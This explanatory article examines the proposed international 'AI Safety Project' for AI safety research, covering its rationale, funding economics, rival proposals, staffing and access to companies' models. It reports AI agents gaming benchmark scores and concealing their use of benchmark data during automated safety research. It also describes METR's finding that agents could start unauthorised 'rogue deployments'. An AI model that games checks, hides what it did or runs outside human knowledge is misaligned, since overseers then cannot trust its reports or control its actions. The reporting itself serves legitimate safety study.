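# The "AI Safety Project": a CERN-like international collaboration for AI safety research

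## What the AI Safety Project is and why it was proposed

The AI Safety Project is a proposed international institution for technical research on making advanced AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues described it in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) as one of four bodies that could help govern AI across borders. Nobody has since founded an institution under that name. Some of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two "frontier developers" (companies that train the most capable AI models of their time). Most of the others were at universities, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal and Robert Trager at Oxford.

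The proposal arose partly from concern that AI can cause harm across borders. Someone in one country can use a model trained in a second to write malware or design a dangerous chemical, and people in a third may suffer the damage. A government that regulates only its own developers leaves its citizens exposed to harm from models developed elsewhere, and it may hesitate to regulate even its own developers if it fears falling behind a rival. A second concern was that many societies with the most to gain from AI lack the computing power, training and infrastructure to use it.

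By the summer of 2023, several public figures had cited existing institutions as models for international work on AI. The UN Secretary-General had discussed a body inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the chair of the British government's new AI taskforce had earlier suggested an AI project modelled on CERN, according to a summary of the paper published under the same title (Ho, 2023). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* instead starts with eight jobs that might need doing internationally, from safety research to the control of computer chips, and then sorts them into institutions.

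"International Institutions for Advanced AI" describes four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would develop or buy cutting-edge AI and give underserved societies access to it. The AI Safety Project would conduct research on AI safety.

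The Project's models were CERN and ITER. CERN is a particle physics laboratory founded in 1954 on the Franco-Swiss border near Geneva. Its member states run it, and researchers from many countries use its accelerators (CERN, *Who we are*). ITER is a fusion experiment under construction in southern France. It has seven members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States), which share the costs, results and intellectual property (ITER, *In a Few Lines*).

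The Project would recruit engineers and leading experts from AI, AI safety and other relevant fields, and give them a large amount of computing power and access to advanced models. Ho and colleagues suggest that some researchers would study and test models to learn whether the models behave as intended and whether they have dangerous capabilities. Others would develop training methods that reduce risky behaviour, or work out how to deploy systems safely, which includes securing them, monitoring them and responding to accidents.

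The analogy with CERN is loose in one important way. CERN builds the accelerators that its physicists use, whereas the Project would study models that belong to companies. It would need agreements with those companies to get access, and they may not want to sign. The proposal lists this among the main obstacles.

CERN and ITER are also intergovernmental bodies, but the Project need not be one. Much of the world's expertise in AI safety is in companies and civil society groups, and Ho and colleagues want the Project to be organised to benefit from it. Because perceptions of AI risk differ so much around the world, they expect the founders to be those who already take the risks seriously, such as the American and British governments, the leading AI companies and some civil society groups. In the long run they want broad membership. A safety technique protects people only if developers use it,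 and they hope that developers and regulators everywhere will recognise research from a body in which their own country takes part.

### Why a joint project might speed up research

According to the paper's general discussion, international safety research may be worthwhile if it speeds up progress or extends the reach of the results. The project's broad membership is meant to extend that reach. The rest of the rationale is an argument, in several steps, about the speed of progress.

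The case for the Project starts with scale and resources. Examining the inner workings of a large model requires its weights (the numbers set during training) and enough chips to run experiments. Two months earlier, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond had observed that few researchers had unrestricted access to large models and that fewer still had the computing power for extensive tests. The post followed up an essay in Politico that Ho and colleagues cite as a precursor of their own idea. Hammond attributed much of the gap between what models could do and what anyone understood about them to this shortage. He proposed a national project in which the American government would compel the leading companies to take part. The AI Safety Project would be voluntary and international, but it is meant to address the same shortage.

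The project was also proposed to improve coordination. People who work on safety in separate companies and universities may duplicate one another's work or repeat a failure that nobody published. Ho and colleagues expect a single research community to share information faster. They also want strong leaders to direct the work toward the most critical questions, which a scattered field cannot easily do.

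The Project's proposers also hope that its international prestige would attract able researchers who would otherwise work on something else, and that its computers, engineers and model access would make them productive. Much depends on these newcomers, because the proposers describe safety talent as very scarce, and hiring only existing safety researchers would largely relocate work already being done. CERN's standing among physicists makes this plausible, but CERN has few rivals for young physicists who want to work with the largest accelerators, while the Project would have to compete with several companies for young AI researchers.

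The proposal explains how the Project would produce its benefits but includes no measurements. It also includes no estimate of how much faster research would go, or of how large the Project would have to be before the benefits appeared.

### Safety research as a public good

The reasons so far support doing more safety research and doing it together, but they don't explain why the world would otherwise fail to fund it. A single sentence in a footnote gives an economic explanation. AI safety is a public good, so it may be underfunded by default, and the Project would give the parties a place to contribute jointly. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each party is tempted to let others pay.

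Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose there are ten countries, and every $1 of safety research is worth $0.30 to each of them, whoever paid for it, or $3 in total. A country that pays the dollar on its own gets back $0.30 and is $0.70 worse off. If every country considers only its own gains and losses, none pays, and the group forgoes $3 of benefit for each dollar it saves.

If each of *n* countries gains *b* dollars from a dollar of research, the group profits when *n* × *b* is more than 1, but a country acting alone profits only when *b* is more than 1. With ten countries, research worth between $0.10 and $1 to each country per dollar spent would go unfunded, even though the group would profit from it.

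Joint funding changes the sums. The table keeps the same invented figures and varies the number of countries that put in $1 each.

| Countries paying $1 each | Gain to every country | Net result for a payer | Net result for a non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.30 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| 3 | $0.90 | −$0.10 | +$0.90 |
| 4 | $1.20 | +$0.20 | +$1.20 |
| 9 | $2.70 | +$1.70 | +$2.70 |
| 10 | $3.00 | +$2.00 | (none left) |

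With four members, each country comes out $0.20 ahead, even though six others get the results for free. A group of exactly four is also fairly stable. If one country left, the remaining three would lose money and presumably stop, so the country that left would lose its $0.20 too. This fits well with the proposal for a small founding group. Expanding the group is harder, because a fifth country would gain $0.50 by joining but $1.20 by staying out. If all ten joined, any one of them could increase its gain from $2.00 to $2.70 by leaving, as long as the other nine carried on.

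Other writers have reached the same conclusion without the calculation. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), parties systematically underinvest in safety because they can free-ride on others' spending, even when they all recognise the collective benefit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that all nations and companies, including those that see themselves as competitors, have an interest in collaborating on certain safety research. The restriction to certain research matters because the example above is too simple in ways that affect how much of the field the argument covers.

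The example treats the ten countries as equals. A country with a very large AI industry, or with a great deal to lose from an accident, might gain more than $1 from each dollar of research and would then fund it without any agreement. Suppose one of the ten gains $1.20 and the others still gain $0.30 each. The large country funds research by itself, but the returns presumably fall as the best projects get done, and it stops when the next dollar is worth only $1 to it. If everyone's gains have shrunk in proportion, that next dollar would still be worth $3.25 to the group as a whole. A big funder therefore makes the shortfall smaller without removing it. The joint project would then add to what the big funder already does, which is a weaker case to put to a finance ministry.

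Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, because a developer whose model gives dangerous answers or ignores instructions will lose customers. Hammond's post for the Foundation for American Innovation lists the major AI companies among the leading organisations in alignment research, the branch of safety research concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. But companies leave undone the work that is expensive and improves no product. Hammond's example is spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a deliberately inefficient model because its inner workings would be easier to understand.

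*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly distinguishes exploratory research from steady incremental improvement. Exploratory research has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to others, so there is good reason to suspect that too little of it gets done. The public-good argument therefore supports outside funding for the part of AI safety that needs exploratory research, but nobody has established how large that part will be. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a post that accompanied the paper proposing the Project, Ho (2023) treats it as an open question which elements of safety research suit collaboration and which companies should do by themselves.

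There are other remedies for underfunding besides an international laboratory. The same work on insurance describes public grants as essential, and also suggests that governments could require AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual insurer they jointly own, which would in effect make them partners in safety research. Measures like these can address free-riding among companies in one country. They do less about free-riding between countries, because a government that pays for grants still faces the same $0.70 loss, so the case for the Project is strongest at the international level.

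Even there, the Project would not end free-riding, because its purpose requires it to publish its safety findings for anyone to use. Ho and colleagues offer a partial answer in another footnote. Safety-relevant results would be public, but other inventions with commercial value would belong to the member states collectively, or the Project would license them to members at an affordable price. Their precedent is CERN, whose convention requires it to make its scientific results generally available. According to CERN's intellectual property policy, its member states have also asked that its inventions benefit their own research institutes and industry.

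In the invented example, the by-products would have to be worth more than $0.70 to a newcomer for every dollar it paid, and the newcomer would have to be unable to get them any other way. These conditions are hard to meet, since even CERN makes some of its technology open to all, including White Rabbit, an openly licensed system that synchronises equipment to within a few picoseconds. An AI laboratory's most saleable inventions would also probably be techniques that make models more capable, which a safety institution may not want to produce.

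There is also some doubt about the label "public good". In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on experience from climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether and how the idea helps with AI. Trager is an author of both works. The label fits published research better than AI safety itself, which the 2023 footnote calls the public good. Anyone can use a published test without leaving less for others. But whether a model is safe depends on what its developer does with the test, and more research funding will not by itself make careless developers take more care.

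### How far the authors backed the idea

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the Project. Their summary table matches each of the eight jobs with the objectives it might serve. Under ensuring safe development and use, they put "Yes" for building consensus, setting standards and helping countries to apply them, but only "Maybe" for safety research. They put "No" for safety research under the other three objectives. They think technical progress on reliability and misuse will likely be a priority, but that it remains to be seen whether the Project would be the most effective way to achieve it. They are unsure because access to models is difficult to obtain and the Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies where frontier AI is built.

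This may not mean much, since they hedge about all four institutions and do not claim that their grouping is the most promising one. Still, they call the aim of the Commission worthwhile in most circumstances, and they say nothing as positive about the Project. More recently, Bengio has also advocated a body much closer to the Governance Organization. In October 2026 he was among around 400 scientists who called for an international organisation to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, as Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The letter followed a series of security incidents, so it is weak evidence about what he thinks of joint research.

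The authors were open to combining the Project with another institution. They call the Commission and the Project an obvious pairing. The Commission could do research to supplement its reports, or the Project could start by summarising the state of knowledge and gradually become the place where experts reach a common view. They also suggest that a Frontier AI Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway, and could become a world-leading Safety Project with extra money. This merger would put safety researchers inside an organisation that might also build frontier AI, a much larger undertaking than that described in the rest of the proposal.

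## Choosing the mission: safety research alone, or building advanced AI as well

The founders of a joint AI institution have to decide its purpose before they can settle its size, members or rules. The label "CERN for AI" gives them little guidance, because people use it for institutions with quite different purposes. When the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) announced a debate on the idea, it credited the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with first suggesting it in public, at a Geneva summit in 2017. The centre then asked whether such a body should train frontier AI, apply AI to socially desirable ends or do fundamental research, including safety research.

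*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) distinguishes four technical objectives for a CERN for AI. It could supply computing power to any large AI research project. It could apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. It could try to improve people's understanding and control of AI systems, which is the AI Safety Project's purpose. Or it could train frontier models itself, aiming to do so safely and share the benefits widely. In practice, safety research and frontier development are hard to separate, because safety is a stated reason for several plans to build frontier models.

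### What the rival proposals would build

CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, has campaigned for shared research facilities since 2018. Its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned computing infrastructure, along with research and "pre-competitive" development, meaning work done before companies turn it into rival products. In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a "CERN of AI". The Commission then offered a series of supercomputers, called the AI Gigafactories, and research grants. In 2026 the network's chair and deputy chair, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, complained in Science Business that the Commission had taken the name and used it for something else.

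Hoos and Irgens want the features that in their view made CERN succeed, including a binding treaty, stable public funding, independence from industry and from the Commission, and a single site where scientists work for a while before going home. Their complaint is mostly about the institution's form. They say its purpose would be to restore Europe's technological sovereignty, so an institution could meet all their conditions and still do little safety research.

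Shared computing is also expensive. Pierre Baldi, of the University of California, Irvine, thinks that centres costing $10 million to $100 million, each shared by a small group of universities, would fall short of the computing power needed by at least two orders of magnitude. That implies a cost of $1 billion or more. Others doubt that the machines need to be in one place. The Commission's chief scientific advisers preferred a distributed institute, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, and *How to lobby for large international science projects* reports similar criticism of CAIRNE's plan from other scientists.

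Switzerland has already launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) to apply AI for public benefit. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the network pools computing power, data and talent from partners around the world for projects in areas such as climate, agriculture, health and humanitarian aid. ICAIN can do this without competing with the leading developers, but it does not study how to make their models safe.

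In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance of AI*, an October 2023 post, Marcus counts himself among those who still favour a CERN for AI safety, provided that it balances the different risks AI poses.

The most ambitious plans include building frontier AI. Miles Brundage, who co-authored the 2023 proposal for the Project, later sketched a much larger plan in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, though he is not sure it is the right one. Companies and countries would merge their frontier work into one civilian project, in four stages. They would first develop secure chips and data centres, so that nobody could steal the model weights. They would then do safety research together and agree on a plan for making AI more capable. Only after that would they build AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally they would distribute weaker versions of it around the world.

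Brundage's safety stage includes much of the work the Project would do. The companies would test one another's models, and outside scientists would study the inner workings of the most capable ones, either on site or through specially designed interfaces. But he treats this work as preparation for building more powerful AI.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to build its own frontier models. Its report *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, makes trustworthy AI the project's core mission and asks for €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing power. The project would have one site for researchers and one to five for computers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a wider partnership of "bridge powers" (roughly, capable countries other than the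 United States and China) could also produce frontier models, and needs to do so to protect its members' sovereignty, economies and security.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also spoken of joint development. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other major AI company were willing. "I think so," he replied, adding that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) came close. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes Robert Wright's newsletter account of the exchange. The answer commits Hassabis to little because it depends on all the other major companies agreeing.

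The table compares four of the plans on the terms that a prospective member would probably ask about first.

| Plan | Members | Money | Private developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project, Ho and colleagues | Governments, companies and civil society groups that already take the risks seriously; more later | No estimate | Continue to build models and give the Project access |
| CAIRNE's research centre, Hoos and Irgens | EU states and like-minded countries, under a treaty | Public funds only | Have no direct control over the centre |
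| European frontier laboratory, Juijn and colleagues | EU countries, open to like-minded partners | €30–35 billion over three years | May co-fund it after screening and build on its research |
| Merged frontier project, Brundage | A small but growing group of companies and countries | Members pool resources | Continue to exist, but the joint project becomes the leading developer |

### What a body gains and loses by building its own models

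A body that only studies models needs enough chips for its experiments, but it can be much smaller than one that trains models at the frontier, which has to keep pace with companies like Microsoft. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in Europe's eight shared public supercomputers, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. They also reported that the largest cloud companies had almost doubled their spending on data centres within a year. A three-year budget for frontier training that looks competitive when governments approve it may therefore be inadequate by the time the machines are running.

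A project limited to safety research also adds less to competition. Brundage thinks the intense competition between several companies with similar capabilities is very dangerous, because none of them can easily take more time over safety. A publicly funded laboratory that tried to catch up with them would be another competitor, and the governments funding it would want to see results.

The main drawback of a safety-only mission is that the project would depend on models owned by others. A body that trains its own models can observe them from the start of training, and nobody can withdraw its access. It can also make models that no company would pay for, such as Hammond's deliberately inefficient one.

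Sastry and colleagues offer further reasons for joint frontier development. A project with representative, democratically accountable members would have more legitimacy than private companies to make decisions that could affect all of humanity. If each new frontier developer has to spend heavily on safety and security before it starts, protecting a single project may cost less than protecting many. The joint project could stop if a member became worried about the next step. Countries could build trust by taking turns raising their contributions, since a country that has put most of its resources into the joint project has less left for a secret one.

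They also give the main counterargument, which is that several developers working in parallel may try more approaches to safety, and some of what those developers learn will spread. Concentrating development also has a political risk. In the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government could gain control of the only organisation with the technology. Sastry and colleagues say that a CERN for AI could be one of the largest expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that there is no widespread agreement on how to govern it.

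Several of these benefits depend on what happens to the existing developers. Brundage's project could be careful because it would be far ahead of everyone else. A European laboratory that started several years behind would have no such lead, and the American companies would have no reason to slow down for it. Unless its founders persuaded the leading companies to join, or governments stopped those companies from carrying on alone, the laboratory would be one more developer and would not bring the benefits of a single project.

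A cheaper option lies between these two missions. A safety laboratory could train small and medium-sized models for its own experiments and rely on companies for the most capable ones. This would let it study training directly without joining the race to build the most advanced AI. It would still need access to the companies' models, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the strongest ones. For an institution that exists to improve safety, this limited right to build seems the best choice unless the leading developers have already agreed to merge or stop.

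### Whether there is any science to pool

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject international development of advanced AI altogether. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody has the technical ability to build smarter-than-human AI safely, so bringing researchers together will not produce that ability. They compare such a project to an international collaboration of alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold even if a thousand of them agreed on the best available plan.

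Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the directors would be cautious enough. The directors would have to refuse thousands of research proposals, probably for decades, while scientists promised a cure for cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their safety test after three earlier attempts, and that NASA launched the shuttle Challenger on its last flight after three postponements. People remember these cases because they ended in disaster, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they know less about institutions than about machine intelligence. Still, an organisation whose staff, budget and reputation all depend on building AI will find it hard to conclude that it should not build it.

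The alchemy argument is strongest against a body that intends to build superhuman AI. The Project could be useful even if it never learned how to do that safely. For example, if its researchers devised a test that reliably detected when a model was deceiving its users, developers and governments could act on the result even if nobody knew how to fix the model. The lack of an established science is also a poor reason not to do research, because research is how people acquire that knowledge. Although cooperation did not make alchemists succeed, chemists eventually learned from experiments why the alchemists' methods failed.

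The more difficult problem is that research may supply the missing knowledge only after companies have built the systems that require it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that even an international project would need a ban on development everywhere else to give its researchers enough time. The Project would have no power to impose one. Its founders could reasonably promise better tests and a better understanding of existing models, but not a solution to the safety problem before somebody builds superhuman AI.

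### Whether inspection should come first

Another objection is that safety research is useful but doing more of it is not the priority. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, argues that the bottleneck is political will. He says that AI companies do not apply the best practices that already exist. If so, even ten times as much research would be largely wasted without better enforcement.

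On this view governments should first agree on limits that no developer may cross, and then set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, describes the basic version, in which the agency has access to parts of the supply chain for computing power, knows where the biggest data centres are and can inspect them. A laboratory, by contrast, might let politicians appear to act while leaving companies free to do as they like.

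The usual reply is that inspectors cannot enforce a safety standard unless they know how to measure safety. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier therefore argues for an international body to study AI risks as a first step towards regulation. Segerie gives the example of the EU AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act on the largest models. The office asked outside organisations to produce the tests and benchmarks it needs for enforcement, and many formed consortia to apply.

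This example only partly supports the Project, because it confirms that regulators need research but also suggests they can commission it without founding an international laboratory. However, Segerie agrees that much of the research that would have helped with the EU's code of practice for AI developers did not arrive quickly enough. A standing laboratory with its own computers might have started earlier.

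The knowledge inspectors need depends on the rule they enforce. Segerie favours a pause based on computing power because he thinks evaluating companies' compliance is extremely messy. Inspectors could enforce such a pause without knowing much about how models behave. Sastry and colleagues explain that frontier training can be detected and measured because it often takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But they warn that better algorithms and hardware can weaken rules based on computing power over time, and that some specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little of it. A rule covering those models would have to refer to what they can do, and inspectors would need tests to check that.

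Inspection also has limits. An analysis in Lawfare describes the difficulties that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons have faced in cases from Iran, Syria and Russia. Governments may not have to choose between inspection and a joint project. Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, proposed an inspectorate and a joint AI project that would reinforce each other, according to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*. Under his plan, only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe practices could import large numbers of chips. His joint project would train frontier models, but a safety laboratory could also support the inspectorate.

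The objection is right about priorities if a treaty is achievable soon and the Project would delay it, but there is less reason to wait if a treaty is several years away. A few governments and companies can start a voluntary laboratory without the consent of every major power, and treaty inspectors could later use its tests.

### How drift towards competitiveness would show

The European debate shows how easily a body can keep safety in its name while its purpose changes. Juijn and colleagues call the safety and reliability of frontier AI perhaps the most significant reason for their plan, but their summary begins with Europe's economic performance and then turns to external security. In October 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* justified the spending largely by the need to catch up with the United States and China. *Building CERN for AI*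 (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) includes a section headed "An international institution that advances European goals". This doesn't make the writers' interest in trustworthy AI insincere, but the laboratory's leaders would have several goals and would need to know which one takes precedence.

The founding document should therefore state what happens when safety and competitiveness conflict. If it measures success by market share, the number of start-ups or the rank of the laboratory's models, managers will have a reason to postpone safety work that improves none of these. A mandate to build "trustworthy AI" is too vague to prevent this, since making a commercial assistant more reliable would satisfy it. A narrower mandate could require the body to produce tests and methods that other developers can use. It could also forbid the body from training a model more capable than any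 existing one unless members vote to change its mission.

A budget can show a shift in priorities that the mandate does not, but only if it separates safety research from the development of more capable models. Suppose a laboratory starts with 10,000 chips and uses 8,000 of them for safety research. Three years later it has 50,000 chips and uses 12,000 for safety research. Its director can truthfully report that safety research has grown by half, although its share of the chips has fallen from 80% to 24%.

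Brundage expects something like this and regards it as part of the plan. Once the joint project moved from safety to building, it could start reassigning computing power from automated safety research to automated capabilities research. He also expects cooperation on safety to create some "soft pressure" to combine the companies' development work. Founders who want only a safety laboratory would have to resist that pressure, for instance by publishing how many chip-hours go to each purpose and requiring the members' consent before managers move any between them. Private co-funding deserves the same scrutiny, because a company that pays for computers may expect a say in what they train.

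## Securing researchers, computing power and access to models

A laboratory limited to safety research would still need researchers, chips and access to companies' models. Governments can pay for researchers and chips. Access to models is harder to secure, because a company can refuse it however much money it is offered.

### Researchers

Ho and colleagues object that the Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies. They argue that researchers who work beside developers may understand the systems better, and that each company needs its own staff who know how to make its models safe. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes another worry that researchers who moved to a joint laboratory would be less able to monitor risks on the ground.

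The proposed remedy is to offer company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles. Dual appointments would let them keep working with their companies' systems, but would not add working hours. If 100 company researchers each spent half their time at the Project, it would gain the equivalent of 50 full-time researchers at the companies' expense. This is worthwhile only if their time produces more at the Project, for instance because every developer gets the results. Advisory roles would take less time away from company work, but someone who visits one day a month cannot run experiments.

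Pay makes full-time recruitment difficult. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that AI researchers earn from about $50,000 a year as postdocs to more than $30 million for a few top researchers. These estimates are rough and not specific to safety researchers, but a public laboratory could not match the top offers. Under a dual appointment, a researcher's company could keep paying their salary, but the Project would then have staff who depend financially on a company whose models they study.

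Company and outside researchers can already collaborate without changing employer. Chen, Kirchner and Wen wrote *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) while Chen was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Kirchner worked at Anthropic and Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley. However, one paper is little evidence of where most safety researchers work.

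The Project could also send its own staff into the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, in Japanese). This seems a better answer to the objection than dual appointments, because the researchers work close to the models while an outside body employs them. But it would not give the Project senior staff, and it would work only as long as the companies were willing to host the researchers.

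### Whether AI agents can do the work

If AI agents can do much of the research, the Project may need fewer people. Chen and colleagues tested such agents on ten known failures in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. Each score was the share of the gap to 100% that the method closed, so a rise from 40% to 70% counted as half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark did not improve.

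The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-ranked methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

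Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. The difference in cost is still large. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, against $150 for a researcher. Excluding chips, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, which would pay one researcher for less than seven hours.

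The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation, and others concealed that they had used benchmark data.

Deciding which research is worth doing appears harder to automate. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

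Agents may therefore replace many of the people who run experiments on measurable problems before they replace those who choose the problems, build the benchmarks and notice when a seemingly good result is false. The Project could be smaller than its founders expected in 2023, but it would depend more on experienced researchers, whom companies would least like to lose. Automation would also make the Project more dependent on the companies, because the best agents run on their models. If a company withdrew access, the Project would lose agents that do its research as well as a model it was studying.

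### Computing power

Agents are cheap by the hour, but researchers can use a great many of them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If the Project had 500 researchers who used as much on each of 250 working days, the annual bill would be

500 × $2,400 × 250 = $300 million.

This estimate leaves out salaries and the chips needed to train or examine models. It may also be too low for the agents, because multiplying a median by the number of staff ignores how much the heaviest users spend. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers use up to $23,000 a day. If 50 of the Project's 500 researchers did so and the rest stayed at $2,400, the bill would rise to about $558 million.

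The costs are also rising too fast for a normal public budget. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's median researcher was using a little over $600 a day in mid-August 2026. At that rate, the Project's bill would have been about $75 million. The rise to $300 million since then fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Four more doublings would take the bill to $4.8 billion, so governments could not simply promise to keep up with the companies.

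The Project's researchers may not need to match OpenAI's use of agents. OpenAI gives its researchers its own models, which costs it less than the list price. The Project would pay list prices unless it negotiated better terms, so the agreements that give it models to study should also cover cheap or free use of agents. Heavy use of agents also doesn't guarantee useful work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of multi-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

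Safety researchers outside the companies have had far less computing power. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has offered them a shared cluster of 80 A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, running the cluster for a year costs about $1.4 million, less than half a percent of the $300 million. Eighty chips are enough for many experiments on small models, since each of Chen and colleagues' training runs needed only one newer chip for half an hour, but they are far too few to repeat the training of a frontier model.

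The Project could be useful somewhere between these extremes, and even $300 million a year is far less than the €10 billion or more a year that the Centre for Future Generations wants for building frontier models. It could also start quickly. Chatham House notes that CERN's Large Hadron Collider took over 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build, whereas an AI laboratory can add chips and servers in stages. Chips may be hard to buy, so renting them is the obvious way to start.

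### Why companies hesitate to share models

A researcher with access to a company's model could copy its weights, collect enough of its answers to train an imitation, or learn enough about its design and training to build something similar. Ho and colleagues recognise that any of these could damage the company's business and spread dangerous technology.

Outsiders may also try to break in. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes it lost no sensitive information in either incident. A laboratory that held several companies' model weights would be a far more valuable target.

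Ho and colleagues suggest restricting the Project's membership, separating sensitive information so that fewer people see it, structuring access to the models and reviewing work internally. With structured access, a researcher might send an experiment to the company's computers and receive the results without holding the model's weights. These precautions make it harder for scientists to check one another's work, because a colleague who cannot see the model or repeat the experiment has to trust the result. The Project would therefore need some reviewers with full access.

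How much a company has to share depends on the research.

| Research | Access needed | Whether an older model is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour, such as whether a model helps with a cyberattack | Often only the ability to send it questions | For developing a test, but not for judging a newer model |
| Inspecting a model's internals | Weights and architecture | Often, when the aim is to develop methods |
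| Studying how training produces bad behaviour | Weights, training data, reward rules and versions saved during training | For general causes, if the training records come with it |

Ho and colleagues say that work on a model's internals may not need the latest and most sensitive models. They do not extend this claim to research on training, where it is only partly true. Chen and colleagues' results support using older or smaller models, since the training methods they found also worked on larger ones. But they were looking for ways to correct bad behaviour, which need not reveal its cause. In their trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent used only about 2,400 training examples to bring the model close to the released version's scores on the ten failures. An outside laboratory could have repeated most of the study with open models, but would have needed Anthropic's help for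 that trial.

Older models are of little use for checking a company's claims about its current ones. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that its specific training processes were somewhat unlikely to have produced severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally. An outsider would need the records of those processes to check this. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators a role in assessing "training pipelines and processes" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The Project should ask every company for the same role.

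### What outside evaluators have obtained

The best evidence of what companies will agree to share comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. METR could hardly have reached this conclusion from public models alone.

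The companies had no right of approval over that report, but they could redact private information. Any of them could also have withdrawn silently before approving what METR disclosed about it. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected some decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

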